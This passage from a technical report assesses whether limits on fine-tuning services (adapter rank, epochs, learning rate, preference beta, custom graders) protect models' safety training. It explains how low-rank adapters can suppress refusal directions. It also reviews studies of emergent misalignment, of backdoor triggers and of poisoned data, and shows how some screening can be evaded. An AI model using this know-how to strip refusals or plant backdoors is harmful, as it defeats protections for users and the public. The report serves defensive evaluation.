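The change to the matrix is −u(uᵀW). Since uᵀW is a row of numbers, this is again one column multiplied by one row, so its rank is one. In the simplest case, u points along the first output coordinate, and the edit sets the first row of W to zero. A rank-1 adapter can reproduce the edit exactly, with B = −u and A = uᵀW/α.

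Even the lowest possible rank limit therefore does not rule out this change in principle. Limiting which layers an adapter can change would obstruct it more directly. Arditi and colleagues had to edit every matrix that adds to the relevant activity, so an adapter that covers only some of those matrices cannot reproduce the whole edit. Training might still produce a similar result in another way.

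The same algebra applies when refusal depends on several directions. If k perpendicular directions form the columns of a matrix U, the change that suppresses them all is −U(UᵀW), which has rank at most k. An adapter of rank 16 could therefore suppress the five-dimensional cones or the 11 separate directions that the earlier studies of refusal found. An adapter limited to rank 1 or 2 could not suppress five directions in the same matrix, but weakening the most important one might be enough to make the model comply.

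### What the algebra leaves open

The algebra proves that a suitable adapter exists, but training may not find it. Training adjusts A and B to make the customer's example answers more likely, without targeting a particular direction. When the examples are harmful, suppressing refusals would make those answers more likely, so training favors that change. Benign examples favor it much less, and any damage depends on what else training happens to disturb.

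Results from ordinary tasks suggest that training can adapt to a tight limit on rank. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) cites earlier work showing that unrestricted fine-tuning produces changes of 10 to 100 times higher rank than typical adapters have. In the paper's own tests on four customers' datasets, however, adapters of rank 64 achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from training every parameter. Unrestricted training apparently spreads its changes over many more directions than it needs. When Hu and colleagues introduced low-rank adapters, they similarly found that a rank of one or two was enough to adapt GPT-3, whose matrices had a full rank as high as 12,288. None of this work measured refusals, so it makes it plausible that a low-rank adapter could remove them but does not demonstrate it.

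One way to investigate is to look at how evenly a trained adapter uses its rank. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* uses a measure that compares the total strength of a change with the strength of its largest direction:

stable rank = (s₁² + s₂² + …) / s₁²

Here s₁ is the strength of the change in its strongest direction, s₂ the strength in the next, and so on. A change with strengths 10, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4 but a stable rank of only 1.03. If adapters that remove refusals at rank 16 have stable ranks near 1, lowering the limit would probably achieve little.

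The other unknown is how newer models store their safety training. A provider's newer methods might spread refusals over dozens of directions, in which case a low rank limit could offer some protection. Outside researchers cannot check this in a closed-weight model such as Gemini because they cannot see its internal activity, but each provider could measure it on its own models.

### How much a small adapter can learn

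A rank limit restricts how much information an adapter can absorb, but removing refusals takes far less information than teaching new skills. Thinking Machines calculates that a rank-1 adapter on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. It cites earlier research in which neural networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that memorising ordinary text takes at most about 1 bit per token. On those figures, a rank-1 adapter could hold about 6 million bits, and ten harmful examples with 300-token answers would take about 3,000 bits, or 0.05% of that. These numbers are rough, since the storage estimate comes from artificial data and very long training, but the gap is too wide for limited capacity to protect refusals.

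Teaching a model a large body of technical knowledge is more demanding. The rule of thumb in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* is that an adapter should have at least as many parameters as there are tokens in the answers it learns from. For Llama-3.1-8B, that sets a limit of about 3 million tokens at rank 1 and 48 million at rank 16. A customer with 100 million tokens of specialised laboratory records would exceed both. According to the company, a model trained past the limit still learns, only less efficiently. Honest customers with equally large datasets would face the same slowdown.

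Even this restriction has little effect on reinforcement fine-tuning, because a score conveys much less information than an example answer. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each. If each score carries one bit, the run supplied about 320,000 bits, roughly a tenth of the number of parameters in a rank-1 adapter. Consistent with this estimate, rank-1 adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning did. The same reasoning applies to any task that a grader can score in this way, so a rank limit on reinforcement jobs would do little to stop customers from improving a model's ability at hacking, for example.

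A moderate limit on rank seems to do little harm to honest customers running ordinary supervised jobs. O'Neill and colleagues, who work at the model-hosting company Baseten, compared ranks from 8 to 128 on two of their datasets and found small gains up to about rank 64 and almost none beyond it. They used 5,000 examples per job and measured prediction error, but did not check whether customers would notice the difference.

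### Which ranks services allow

Google's limits on rank are among the lowest. Google Cloud lets customers choose an "adapter size" for its closed-weight Gemini models, with a maximum of 8 or 16 depending on the model. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* also lists the five sizes up to 16. Services that tune open-weight models generally allow higher ranks. Fireworks AI accepted ranks up to 128 in its managed service. That service no longer takes new supervised or preference jobs, and Fireworks now directs customers to an interface where they write more of the training program themselves. Alibaba's Qwen Cloud also allows ranks up to 128.

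| Service | Rank settings |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1, 2, 4 or 8 |
| Tinker | Default 32, with a larger rank recommended for large datasets |
| Together AI | Default and maximum vary by model |
| Fireworks AI, managed jobs (closed to new ones) | Default 8, maximum up to 128 depending on the model |
| Fireworks AI, current training interface | Set by the customer |
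| Qwen Cloud | 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128, with a default of 64 |

Some of these services also offer full fine-tuning, which updates every weight instead of training an adapter, so a maximum rank cannot protect the models they offer it for. Together AI offers it for some of its models. On Fireworks AI's current interface, setting the rank to 0 trains all the parameters, for models that support it. Google offers full fine-tuning for open-weight models such as Llama 3.1, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

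The reasons providers give concern cost, speed and quality. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* says that a larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and longer training. Qwen Cloud describes a trade-off between capacity and computing cost. Fireworks AI warns that combining a high rank with long texts may exhaust memory. Together AI cites lower cost and compact files as reasons to use adapters at all, and AWS's customer guide *LoRA* says they give nearly the quality of full fine-tuning for much less money. Hu and colleagues had the same motive. Their method cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and shrank the file for each tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

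None of these explanations is about safety. A provider might have an unpublished safety reason, but Google's limits fit a technical or commercial explanation at least as well. Its maximum is lower for 2.5 Pro than for 2.5 Flash, which could reflect caution about a more capable model, but the less capable 2.0 models also have the lower maximum. If cost keeps the limits low, providers will probably raise them as training gets cheaper or customers ask for more, without treating the decision as a change to their safeguards.

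## What experiments show about rank and damage

Many researchers have shown that adapters can weaken safety training, but few have varied the rank. Those few measured different kinds of damage, and their results conflict. Lower ranks did less damage in image models, but in one large language model, training on insecure code produced the most misbehaviour at the lowest rank.

### Refusals

Choosing adapters over full fine-tuning does not by itself protect refusals. Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in every adapter run on Cao and colleagues' main models. *HyperSafe* (2026), which proposes a way to repair tuned models, reports that LoRA fine-tuning raised the average harmful-response rate from 1–5% to 19–31%. Instruction-following and commonsense data did the most damage. Neither result shows whether a smaller adapter would have done less harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared ranks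 16 and 64, but 16 is the highest setting Google allows for Gemini.

The closest evidence on very low ranks comes from an experiment that added refusals instead of removing them. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) took open-weight reasoning models that answered many harmful requests and trained them on harmful questions paired with refusals. They then measured safety and reasoning. On a 14-billion-parameter model, they compared several ranks, saving a version after each of ten epochs and looking for the best combination of the two scores. Rank 1 gave the best combination when they measured reasoning with competition mathematics, and close to the best with graduate-level science questions.

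If adding a rank-1 change D to a weight matrix makes a model refuse, then adding −D restores the original matrix, and −D also has rank 1. A rank-1 adapter on the same matrices could therefore completely undo refusals learned this way. Providers may well train refusals by other methods that change the weights in many more directions, and a customer would still have to find the right change through training. But the experiment makes it hard to argue that rank 1 is too small to control refusal in a modern model.

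Stable rank measures how evenly a change uses its directions. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained all the parameters of the 14-billion-parameter model to refuse, the changes to most layers had stable ranks between about 40 and 100, but restricting the changes to rank 1 also worked. A provider that found a high stable rank in a tuned model therefore could not conclude that the customer had needed all those directions.

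The choice of layers seemed to matter more than rank. Adapters on 16 middle layers were often enough, while adapters on early or late layers gave worse results. If removing refusals follows the same pattern, a provider might protect them better by keeping adapters out of the middle layers than by lowering the rank. Nobody appears to have tested this on a commercial service, and the restriction could make the service much less useful to honest customers.

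Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, show that an adapter can change a model's willingness to answer with little effect on its skills. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 4,000 adversarial requests, each paired with a safe reply. Training an adapter cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 18.3% to 0.45%, while the model's score on a mathematics test went from 45.8 to 45.6. Training every parameter on the same data cut the success rate slightly further, to 0.05%, but lowered the mathematics score to 32.6. This training was meant to make the model safer, but an adapter's small effect on skills would also suit a customer who wants to remove refusals and keep everything else the model knows.

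### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad data. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned models on ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code, without any acknowledgement of the flaws. When they asked the models questions unrelated to code, some answers were misogynistic or expressed an intention to destroy humanity. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time.

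An emergently misaligned model can respond badly to a harmless question, whereas a model that has lost its refusals gives harmful help when a user asks for it. The misaligned model has not necessarily learned any dangerous skill.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a corresponding difference inside Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model. Training on insecure code moved the model's activity 2.4 units away from refusal, along the kind of direction that Arditi and colleagues identified, and training on secure code moved it 5.3 units away. Along a separate direction associated with misaligned answers, insecure code moved the activity 7.9 units and secure code only 0.4.

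In the most informative test of rank so far, the same researchers trained adapters of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64 on Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples of insecure code, with the same learning rate and 750 training steps each time. They asked each tuned model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, and had another language model grade the replies. The share of replies that were both coherent and misaligned fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. For a rank-1 adapter trained on secure code, the share was 0.25%.

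The rate of misalignment among coherent prose answers fell from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64. Higher-rank models also replied with code more often, which left fewer answers in which misalignment could show, but the drop among prose answers means this does not explain the trend.

For this kind of damage, the tightest limit on rank gave the worst result, but the learning rate also mattered. The researchers had predicted that rank 1 would do more damage than rank 64 at every learning rate, but it did not at the lowest one. The table shows the percentage of all answers that were misaligned.

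| Learning rate | Rank 1 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.00001 | 10.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.00003 | 3.8 | 0.6 |

At the lowest learning rate, the rank-1 adapter learned almost nothing. The rank-64 adapter learned the task and produced four times as much misalignment as it did at the middle learning rate. Drake and Eberstadt therefore describe a dose effect, in which rank and learning rate together determine how far the training goes. Every rank-64 adapter fitted the training data better than every rank-1 adapter, so the experiment varied both rank and how much the models learned.

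Another problem is that the comparison of ranks used one random seed. When the researchers repeated the rank-32 run with other seeds, the rate ranged from 0.1% to 5.5%. The rate for rank 64 falls inside that range, so the difference between ranks 32 and 64 could be random, but the rate for rank 1 is well above the range.

The measurements also support the idea that limiting an adapter's rank does not limit the size of the change it can make. They imply that the rank-1 adapter shifted the model's average internal activity by about 88 units, more than the rank-32 adapter's shift of about 79.

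Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a smaller adapter might cause broader misbehaviour because its low rank leaves too little capacity to learn the specific habit of writing insecure code. The model already has a general tendency towards bad behaviour, and strengthening that tendency makes the insecure examples more likely while using little capacity. A larger adapter can learn the narrow habit separately. To support this explanation, they found that a rank-32 adapter's changes to the weights were 3.7 times as concentrated along the misalignment direction as chance would predict, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. However, the concentration did not appear when they built the misalignment direction from independent data, which weakens this part of the argument.

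The effect of rank also depends on the model. When Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-7B were tuned on insecure code, their rate of emergent misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. However, emergent misalignment can occur in Qwen2.5-14B even at low rank. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied it in 2025 in a version they had tuned with a rank-1 adapter.

The choice between an adapter and full fine-tuning mattered much less when the training data was openly harmful. Drake and Eberstadt tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 7,000 examples of bad medical advice released by Turner and colleagues. A rank-32 adapter produced 25.1% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning produced 22.1%, each in a single run. With insecure code, the averages over four seeds were 3.4% and 0.3%, respectively.

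A software company might upload careless code without meaning any harm, and a low rank limit could make the resulting model worse. Someone who deliberately uploads harmful advice would probably succeed at rank 32 or with no limit. These experiments did not test harmful advice at lower ranks.

### Accidental damage in image models

The clearest evidence in favour of low rank comes from image generators. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) studied versions of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had altered to stop them producing nudity, violence or other unwanted content. They fine-tuned these versions on about 5,000 captioned everyday photographs, then checked whether the unwanted content had returned. The photographs contained nothing harmful, so the experiment tested for accidental damage.

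They compared ranks 4, 8 and 16 on three versions of Stable Diffusion and four methods of removing content. In all 12 combinations, safety was best at rank 4 and worst at rank 16. These are the robustness scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where higher is better:

| Method of removing content | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 0.194 | 0.087 | 0.061 |
| ESD | 0.981 | 0.942 | 0.867 |
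| SPM | 0.742 | 0.571 | 0.398 |
| UCE | 0.923 | 0.819 | 0.671 |

The scores make the effect look larger than it probably was. Alam and colleagues define robustness as

R = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

where Δ is the rise in a harmfulness score that runs from 0 to 100. With no change at all, Δ is 0 and R is 0.5. A fall from 0.742 to 0.398, as for SPM, corresponds to a move from about 1.1 points less harmful than before fine-tuning to about 0.4 points more harmful. If the published scores follow this formula, going from rank 4 to rank 16 added between 1.2 and 2.3 points of harmfulness in every combination. The trend is consistent, but the amounts are small.

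The method originally used to remove content mattered more than rank. ESD at rank 16 still scored far higher than AdvUnlearn at rank 4. If language models behave similarly, a provider may gain more from better safety training than from a lower rank limit.

It is also unclear whether only rank changed. The default was rank 8 with α, the constant that scales the adapter, set to 16. If α stayed at 16 throughout, the multiplier α/r fell from 4 at rank 4 to 1 at rank 16, so the higher-rank adapters did more damage despite a smaller multiplier. That would strengthen the case against high ranks. If α rose with rank, the comparison is closer to one of rank alone.

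Alam and colleagues also found that adapters generally preserved safety better than full fine-tuning, although full fine-tuning preserved it better with four of their 11 methods for removing content. This comparison is weaker evidence about rank because the adapters were trained for one to three epochs and the full models for 10 to 20.

The larger problem is that these results are hard to apply to chatbots. The image models' developers weakened the link between certain words and pictures instead of making the models refuse requests, and fine-tuning on ordinary photographs may restore that link. Refusal in a language model depends on other mechanisms, and a customer who trains on harmful examples directly trains the model not to refuse. The study makes it plausible that a low rank reduces accidental damage, but it did not test deliberate attacks by fine-tuning.

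### Backdoors and wrong labels

A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as an odd string of characters, that makes a model misbehave whenever it appears in the input. An attacker can plant one by adding altered examples to the training data. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared backdoors with a cruder attack that mislabels randomly chosen training examples. They tested ranks from 4 to 512 on BERT-large, a much older and smaller language model, which they trained to classify text.

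Models fine-tuned at lower ranks were more resistant to backdoors but more easily harmed by wrong labels in the training data. Wrong labels sharply reduced accuracy once the rank fell below a threshold, which was about 16 on a set of film reviews. On clean data, rank made little difference. The researchers advise customers worried about backdoors to use the lowest rank that still performs well.

Their explanation starts from how much training on one example affects the model's response to another. Let x and x′ be the inputs that two examples produce at some layer. At the start of training, the layer's contribution to this influence is

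full fine-tuning: xᵀx′
adapter: xᵀAᵀAx′

where A is the adapter's first matrix. Since A has only r rows, AᵀA discards everything about the inputs except their components in at most r directions. A backdoor works best when the model can treat inputs with the trigger separately from those without it, and fewer directions leave less room for that separation. Wrong labels do their damage by pulling against the correct ones, and a model with fewer directions has less ability to keep the errors from distorting everything else.

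The theory assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that these influences stay constant during training, neither of which is true of a real model. It also predicted that the spread of A's random starting values would affect resistance to wrong labels, but the spread had almost no effect.

Rank was probably not the only difference between the runs. Liang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00003 for low-rank adapters and one-tenth of that for high-rank adapters. A lower learning rate should make a backdoor harder to learn, yet the high-rank adapters learned it more readily, so the learning rate does not explain the backdoor result. It could explain the result on wrong labels, because a model that learns more slowly may also pick up fewer errors.

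The researchers also ran a test closer to a provider's concerns. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the Alpaca dataset, with 2% of the examples altered so that a trigger would make the model answer harmful requests. They compared adapters with full fine-tuning on three kinds of backdoor, but did not compare different ranks. Adapters gave very little protection. The triggers worked on 84.8%, 88.9% and 84.8% of requests after adapter training, and on 90.9%, 92.9% and 86.9% after full fine-tuning. These percentages are consistent with a test of 99 requests, which would make the differences six, four and two requests.

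For honest customers, the finding about wrong labels may matter more. Businesses often train classifiers on records that employees labelled in a hurry. If other models behave like BERT-large, a strict limit on rank could make these classifiers more sensitive to labelling mistakes, even though the limit would seem harmless in tests on clean data.

### Learning new skills

Limiting rank is more likely to restrict what a model can learn than to protect its refusals. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues compared adapters with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. According to Drake and Eberstadt's summary, low-rank adapters tended to gain less ability in the new subject but preserved more of what the model could do before.

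*LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, suggests that an adapter can match full fine-tuning on a small dataset but falls behind when the training data exceeds its capacity.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman reach a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model, in which a system that has learned one task by linear regression then learns another. An adapter can fit the new task well only if its rank is comparable to the number of independent directions the task requires. Any rank beyond that requirement damages the old ability, roughly in the proportion

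damage to old ability ∝ (rank − directions the new task needs) / directions the old ability uses

Suppose, for illustration, that refusing takes one direction and troubleshooting a laboratory procedure takes 50, although nobody has measured the second number. A limit of rank 8 would then let a customer remove the refusals completely but prevent the model from learning the laboratory skill properly. The formula also implies that a low rank helps preserve the model's existing abilities, including any dangerous ones, while the customer removes its refusals.

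Real models are far more complicated than linear regression, and an adapter changes many matrices at once, so its rank in each one does not directly give a number of skills. The insecure-code experiment still shows how a limit on rank can restrict learning more than damage. At the middle learning rate, the rank-1 adapter fitted its training data less well than the rank-64 adapter, with a final error of 0.198 compared with 0.145, but produced eight times as much broad misalignment. About 10% of the coherent code from each model was insecure, so the rank-1 adapter's poorer fit did not make its code safer.

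Even for new skills, limiting rank is not a reliable safeguard. None of these studies measured knowledge of weapons or the ability to attack computer systems. Programming and mathematics are reasonable substitutes because they require real learning, but a dangerous skill may need only a small addition to what a capable model already knows, such as a few missing steps in a procedure, and that takes up very little of an adapter's capacity. In reinforcement fine-tuning, even a rank-1 adapter can be enough.

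### The missing experiment

An experiment to isolate the effect of rank would need to vary it on a frontier model while holding the data, the number of training steps and the size of the change fixed. The size of the change is the hardest of these to control. Drake and Eberstadt fixed the data and steps, but the higher-rank adapters still learned more. Adjusting the learning rate so that all ranks learned equally well would introduce another difference between the runs.

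One solution is to train each adapter at several learning rates and compare versions that changed the model by the same amount. Researchers could measure the change in the weights by summing the squared entries of (α/r)BA, the update the adapter adds to each matrix. They could also measure the change in behaviour by how far the tuned model's predictions on ordinary text differ from the original's. These measures may disagree, since a small change to some weights can have a large effect on predictions, so it would be sensible to report both.

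The experiment would need at least three kinds of training data: harmful examples that teach compliance, ordinary customer data, and technical material the model does not already know. After each run, the researchers would test refusals and skills separately. They would need to use several random seeds, because the same rank-32 job produced anywhere from 0.1% to 5.5% misaligned answers.

If refusals weakened equally at ranks 1 and 16 for changes of the same size, providers could stop relying on a rank limit to protect them. The limit might still be worthwhile on services that tune models close to a dangerous level of ability if the model also learned much less of the technical material at rank 1.

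A provider could run all of this on its own models, but outsiders could do only part of it. A researcher could tune a Gemini model at each available adapter size, using the same training file and number of epochs, and compare the results. Without access to the weights, however, the researcher could not tell how much each adapter had changed them.

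## Limits on training length, learning rate and method

Longer training and larger parameter updates let fine-tuning move a model further, and a rank limit does not cap that distance. Most providers let customers raise both the training length and the learning rate well above the defaults. Lower settings seem to reduce accidental damage to safety training, but they do little to protect it when the training file contains harmful examples.

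### How far a job can move a model

Training proceeds in steps. At each one, the service takes a batch of examples, calculates a gradient (how to change each parameter so that the model fits those examples better) and updates the parameters. Apart from rounding,

steps = epochs × examples / batch size

Training on ten examples for five epochs takes 50 steps with a batch size of 1, but only 5 with a batch size of 10.

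Developers usually train language models with the Adam optimiser or a close variant. At each step, Adam changes a parameter by

−(learning rate) × m / √v

where m is a running average of the parameter's recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. If the gradients stay about the same, m/√v is close to 1 or −1, so the parameter moves by roughly the learning rate, however large or small the gradients are. If they keep switching sign, m is near zero and the parameter hardly moves. A rough ceiling on the total movement is therefore the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. At a learning rate of 0.00005, that is 0.0025 for 50 steps and 0.00025 for 5. In an adapter, the ceiling applies to the numbers in A and B, and the effect on the model also depends on the scaling constant α.

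A limit on epochs doesn't restrict the other factors in this calculation. Training on fifty examples for one epoch gives as many steps as training on ten examples for five epochs, and doubling the learning rate raises the ceiling as much as doubling the epochs. Google Cloud accepts up to 10 million text examples in a training file for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so even one epoch can be very long. Customers can also use Google Cloud's continuous tuning to add epochs in a later job.

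A provider could instead cap the product of the learning rate and the number of steps, counted across successive jobs. That would close these gaps, but it would not separate harmful jobs from legitimate ones. In the 2023 tests by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7b-Chat answered half of the harmful requests after five steps at a learning rate of 0.00005, a product of at most 0.00025. A sample job published by Microsoft (2026) uses three epochs and a batch size of 1, which gives 300 steps with 100 examples. At 0.00002, the officially recommended learning rate for Llama-2, the product would be at most 0.006, or 24 times as high. A cap strict enough to stop the harmful job would end the legitimate one after about 12 steps.

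### What providers let customers set

In 2023, OpenAI's customers could choose only the number of epochs. According to OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, those who still have access can now also set the batch size and a multiplier on the learning rate. A job with the minimum of 10 examples can run for up to 500 steps. AWS's *Custom model hyperparameters* lists narrower ranges for Nova, Amazon's own closed-weight models, than for the Llama models that AWS also tunes.

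| Service | Epochs | Batch size | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1–50 | 1–256 | Multiplier above 0, no stated maximum |
| Microsoft | Set by the customer | Default is 0.2% of the examples, up to 256 | Multiplier of 0–5 |
| Google, Gemini | Set by the customer, default depends on dataset size | Not among the settings | Multiplier, default 1 |
| Amazon, Nova | 1–5, default 2 | Not among the settings | 0.000001–0.0001, default 0.00001 |
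| Amazon, Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1–10, default 5 | Fixed at 1 | 0.000005–0.1, default 0.0001 |

The multipliers are hard to compare because each applies to a rate that the provider chooses. Amazon publishes actual learning rates. For a given Nova training file, the highest settings allow 25 times as much change to the model as the defaults, with 2.5 times the epochs and 10 times the learning rate. The maximum rate for Llama is 1,000 times the default, so it hardly restricts customers. Amazon can also raise the epoch limit for Llama 3.1 on request, which suggests that the limit is meant to manage resources.

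Microsoft recommends learning-rate multipliers between 0.5 and 2. Its default batch size is 0.2% of the examples, so an epoch takes about 500 steps whether the file has 500 examples or 128,000. With that default, a limit on epochs would also limit steps for all but the largest files. However, customers can override the default, as Microsoft's sample job does.

According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the service pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job when training and grading have cost $5,000. The customer can then use the latest checkpoint or resume the job with no further cost limit. The pause protects customers from unexpected bills but does not restrict anyone willing to pay.

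### Tests of these settings

Qi and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size while training Llama-2 on Alpaca. The official recipe used a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 128. They also tried a rate of 0.00005 and batches of 16, 32 and 64, and found that higher rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to the model's safety. They suggest that larger, less stable updates pull the model further from its safety training. The number of steps may also explain part of the result, since an epoch with batches of 16 has eight times as many steps as one with batches of 128.

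The effect of the number of epochs depended on the data and the model. When Qi and colleagues trained on 100 openly harmful examples, the number of epochs made little difference. It mattered more for the ten examples that filters had failed to flag. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate on these was 7.3% after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. A three-epoch limit would have prevented most of the damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Llama-2's rate had already reached 54.2% after three epochs.

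Later work supports using a lower learning rate to limit accidental damage to safety training. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that the damage from selected harmless-looking examples grew with the learning rate and levelled off above 0.00005. Limiting the size of the dataset looks less promising. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) took models that refused every harmful test request and trained all their parameters on 100 Alpaca examples. Avoiding the examples that conflicted most with safety training cut one model's harmful-response rate from 83% to 54.2%, but the rate stayed above 52% for every model.

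A minimum warm-up (a gradual rise in the learning rate at the start of training) may be worth requiring, because a warm-up of ten steps protected Llama-2 well from accidental damage. Amazon's default for Nova is also ten steps, but customers can set it to zero. AWS recommends a shorter warm-up for small files, because otherwise the learning rate might never reach the value the customer chose. Its formula for Nova Pro divides the number of examples by 320, which gives about three steps for a file of 1,000 examples. Amazon could require a longer warm-up, but customers with small files would then get less training from each epoch.

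### Antibody: making longer training safer

*Antibody* changes both the provider's safety training and the customer's fine-tuning, so that the model learns little from harmful examples even in a long run. During safety training, the provider looks for parameters where small changes barely improve the model's ability to reproduce harmful answers, so harmful examples produce small gradients when the customer's job begins.

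Small gradients can still add up, so the customer's training run also weights each example. It calculates a score

s = log [P(customer's answer | request) / P(refusal | request)]

and converts the scores in each batch into weights that add up to 1. A safety-trained model considers a refusal more likely than a harmful answer, so harmful examples get low scores. With the paper's settings, an example that scores 5 points lower than another gets about 1/150 of its weight. The service recalculates the weights at every step. To stop them from becoming unreliable as the model changes, the provider's safety training also teaches the model to refuse after a simulated harmful update.

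In the main test, the researchers used an adapter to train Llama-2-7B for 20 epochs on 800 grade-school mathematics examples and 200 harmful ones. Antibody reduced the harmful-response rate from 23.9% to 1.2%, while accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 10.9% to 15.1%.

Antibody kept the harmful-response rate below 10% when training ran for 10 to 100 epochs, while the rate under Booster, a competing defence, rose significantly. Antibody weakened noticeably only when the learning rate reached 0.0001, ten times the default. If the other settings stayed at their defaults, the model's weights could move about twice as far in total during that run as in the 100-epoch run, so total movement may matter more than the learning rate itself. Antibody also protects the model only against changes within a small distance of its starting point, and a high learning rate could carry the model beyond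 it.

A limit on the learning rate is a weak safeguard on its own, but it could be worth having to support another one. Nova caps the rate at 0.0001, although the same rate can affect different models and adapters differently.

Antibody was less successful with general instructions. In a single run on AlpacaEval, a set of varied everyday requests, the rate fell only from 39.5% to 24.2%, and the model's answers beat reference answers less often (58.1% of the time instead of 61.4%). The weighting compares only examples in the same batch, so it should do little when every example is harmful. The main tests used files with at most 25% harmful examples. Customers' jobs took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26, a 77% increase that the researchers call marginal.

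### Preference training

Preference fine-tuning adds a setting called beta, which controls how closely the tuned model stays to the original. OpenAI uses direct preference optimisation, which for each pair of answers minimises

loss = −log σ(βg)

Here σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and g is the logarithm of how much training has multiplied the odds of the better answer over the worse one. The pressure to change eases as σ(βg) approaches 1. By the time it reaches 0.9, training has multiplied the odds by 9^(1/β), which is 3 when beta is 2, 81 when it is 0.5 and about 3.5 billion when it is 0.1. (The odds are for whole answers, often hundreds of tokens long, so a huge factor can come from modest changes at each token.)

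A provider could set a high minimum beta to keep tuned models closer to the original. OpenAI accepts any value above 0, up to 2. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* recommends 0.01 to 0.5 and warns that lower values lead to more aggressive updates. Even a high minimum would not protect fully, because the loss compares the tuned model with the original only on the customer's own pairs. If none of those pairs involves a harmful request, the model's refusals could weaken without affecting the loss.

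Preference data also creates a problem for per-sample screening. Training on a pair that contains a refusal and a harmful answer makes the model safer if the customer labels the refusal as better, and less safe if the labels are reversed. A filter that reads each answer without its label cannot distinguish the two cases. It might reject data meant to improve safety, or miss a file in which every answer is mild but the refusals are always labelled worse. An honest customer might upload such a file to stop a medical chatbot from refusing reasonable questions.

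### Reinforcement training and scoring rules

In reinforcement fine-tuning, a provider has to consider the customer's grader as well as the training file, which does not have to contain answers. A grader that gives refusals no credit will push the model towards complying. A customer could write such a grader by accident, for example by scoring every answer on its similarity to a reference text.

Reinforcement training can also improve skills, within limits. According to *The art and science of hyperparameter optimization on Amazon Nova Forge*, an Amazon article reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, it strengthens behaviour that a model can already partly produce. It needs some successes to reward. If a model succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is slightly more than one in four. At a 0.01% success rate, the chance is about one in 300. The risk is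 therefore greatest with models that are already close to a dangerous skill, and the choice of which models to offer matters more than the number of epochs. Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini and, by invitation, on GPT-5.

The number of steps is also a less reliable measure of the amount of training here, because the model may attempt each problem many times. OpenAI lets customers multiply the computing power used for this exploration by up to 10.

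The documented checks on graders are technical. Microsoft has one tool that confirms a grader's configuration is valid before a job starts and another that runs the grader on sample answers. It limits graders written in Python to 256 kilobytes of code and two minutes of running time, and gives them no network access. These measures catch broken graders and protect Microsoft's machines. Microsoft's guide also tells customers to watch for reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task properly, but it describes no review of whether a grader rewards harmful answers.

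A provider could add such a review by checking whether the grader scores a harmful answer higher than a refusal of the same request. This would catch crude attempts to remove refusals. It would help less against training in dangerous skills, since either a security company or a criminal could use a grader that checks whether a program exploits a software flaw.

Some services make the scoring rule harder for the provider to inspect. Microsoft is privately testing graders that run on a remote server, and AI Engineer describes an OpenAI beta in which training can call the customer's own tools and scoring system over the internet. In both cases the provider receives the scores but may not see the code that produces them. In Amazon's Nova Forge, customers can write the grader in code and supply the whole practice environment, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Custom reward functions for multi-turn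 reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge* (2026). If a provider keeps the prompts and the model's answers, it can still screen them as training proceeds.

### Customers who write their own training program

An epoch limit has no clear meaning on services such as Tinker, where the customer writes the training program. The program can return to an example at any time, switch between methods or use an objective that the provider has never seen. The provider still performs each update on its own machines, so it could count the updates, cap the learning rate for each one and measure how much the adapter has changed the model. It could do this for any training method, but it would not learn from this whether the customer was teaching the model to write contracts or to comply with harmful requests.

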